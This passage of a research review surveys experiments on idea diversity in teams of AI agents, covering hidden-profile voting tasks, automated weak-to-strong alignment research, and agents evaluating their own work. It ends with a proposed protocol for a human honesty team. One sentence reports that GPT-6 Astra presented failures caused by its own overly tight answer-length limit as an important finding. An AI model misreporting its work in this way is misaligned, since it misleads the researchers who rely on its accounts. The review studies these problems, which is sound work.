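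| What the agents did | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussed, with another agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchanged facts and doubts for two rounds, then voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Put all their facts in the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the third procedure, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. The procedure did not require agents to disclose everything, and it did not tell them that the others had different information.

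The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, unlike most people in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment, who kept their first choice after reading everything. A team that gives different experiment logs to different agents should therefore have each agent post everything it has found before any agent recommends a method. The gains may be smaller elsewhere, because free discussion did unusually badly on these 18 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55% over all 65 tasks. Li and colleagues had also used GPT-4.1 to select most of the tasks, keeping those it could solve with all the facts but not with only some of them.

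Assigning agents to dissent was as unreliable as it is among people. With one adversarial agent in a group of four, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. When all the GPT-4.1 agents were instructed to be confrontational, the groups couldn't agree on an answer. *Consilience* (2026) likewise describes existing methods for groups of models as only partial solutions.

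### Alignment research from the same or different starting points

The most direct evidence on premature convergence in alignment research comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. This means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise an AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23.

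Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which could share findings and code. In one team, each agent started from a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The other team's agents had no assigned directions. The first team scored 0.97 after five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the second team quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though it still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

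To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of 11 families of methods. They calculated the Shannon entropy, which is highest when the agents are spread evenly over many families. The entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the families, where *p* is the share of agents working on a family. Nine agents on nine families would score 3.17 bits. If seven worked on one family and the other two on separate ones, the score would be 0.99, about the same as for an even split between two families. Entropy stayed high in the team with different directions but soon collapsed in the other team, where many agents chose self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

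This result matches what the models of transient diversity predict, but it comes from comparing only one team with another. Because agents in a team build on each other's results, one lucky discovery could have raised the whole team's score. The winning methods also may not be useful elsewhere. One of the best brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system.

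A later experiment found no such benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each tried to correct one fault in a small model. The range of methods they explored was unrelated to their scores. For each fault, they mostly used one approach, taken from the best-known papers. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

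The researchers also started 30 runs from ideas by experienced alignment researchers. These did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The results may differ because Wen and colleagues gave their agents vague directions, while the later study gave its agents detailed proposals that they had to implement faithfully before changing course. Wen and colleagues also tried specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and got much worse results. Too many of those ideas were about self-training, and others sounded sensible but failed in practice. The later study also used a newer model, and its agents all read the same survey of earlier work, which may have led them to the same method whatever idea they started from.

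Some of the later agents' agreement was probably justified. On two of the faults, they switched to a different training method when it scored better. They could do this because every method got a score within hours, which a team working on the honesty question cannot count on.

Requiring novelty had mixed effects. In two extra runs, agents could pursue a method only if an AI judge rated it sufficiently novel. In a separate audit, the resulting method worked much better than usual against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy. Keeping agents apart seems a poor way to get variety. When agents working on sycophancy could no longer read one another's results, they achieved 17% of the possible improvement, down from 23%, although this was a single run.

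### Models that judge their own work

A model that proposes good ideas may still be poor at testing them or judging the results. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

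In an earlier round of these tests, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could find a training method as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains.

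A much larger trial suggests that agents are more useful for checking results than for proposing new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents that worked for 35 laboratories over 12 weeks and reviewed one another's studies. They checked results reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. In the laboratory that started first, nearly a third of the 62 agents openly corrected something they had claimed before they published the study. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents needed human guidance. People chose the research topics, and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so the trial's setup may partly explain why the agents produced few new ideas.

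A model might also favour its own proposals if it had to rank them alongside human ones. Hiding who wrote each proposal is an easy precaution, but none of these experiments tried it. It may not be enough, because a model could favour its own style without knowing the author. Terwiesch and colleagues tested the effect of style by having GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in the style of its own, and people's willingness to buy the products barely changed. A team could adapt this test by having one model rewrite all the proposals in the same style and another rank both the originals and the rewrites. If the human proposals ranked higher after the rewrite, the judge had probably been responding to style.

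### Using a model in the honesty team's session

The honesty team could add AI systems to its 90-minute session without letting them supply the first proposal.

| Step | Closest test | Models in that test |
|---|---|---|
| Members write their cards before anyone consults a model | People wrote first, and suggestions still narrowed their ideas | One or more chatbots, with people |
| Each member describes a failure, and a model looks for ways to detect it | Solutions to problems that students had chosen were more varied | GPT-4o |
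| The team asks models from several companies | The pool was nearly as varied as the students' ideas | GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
| Agents that read the logs post all their facts before recommending anything | Success rose above 90% | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Agents that run trials start from different, vague directions | One team did much better than another | Claude Opus 4.6 |
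| Members vote without knowing which cards came from a model | None | None |

The facilitator would keep a private record of which cards came from which model. If four cards propose a probe and three came from the same chatbot, the team has at most two independent suggestions. It has only one if the person who wrote the fourth card had asked that chatbot about probes the week before.
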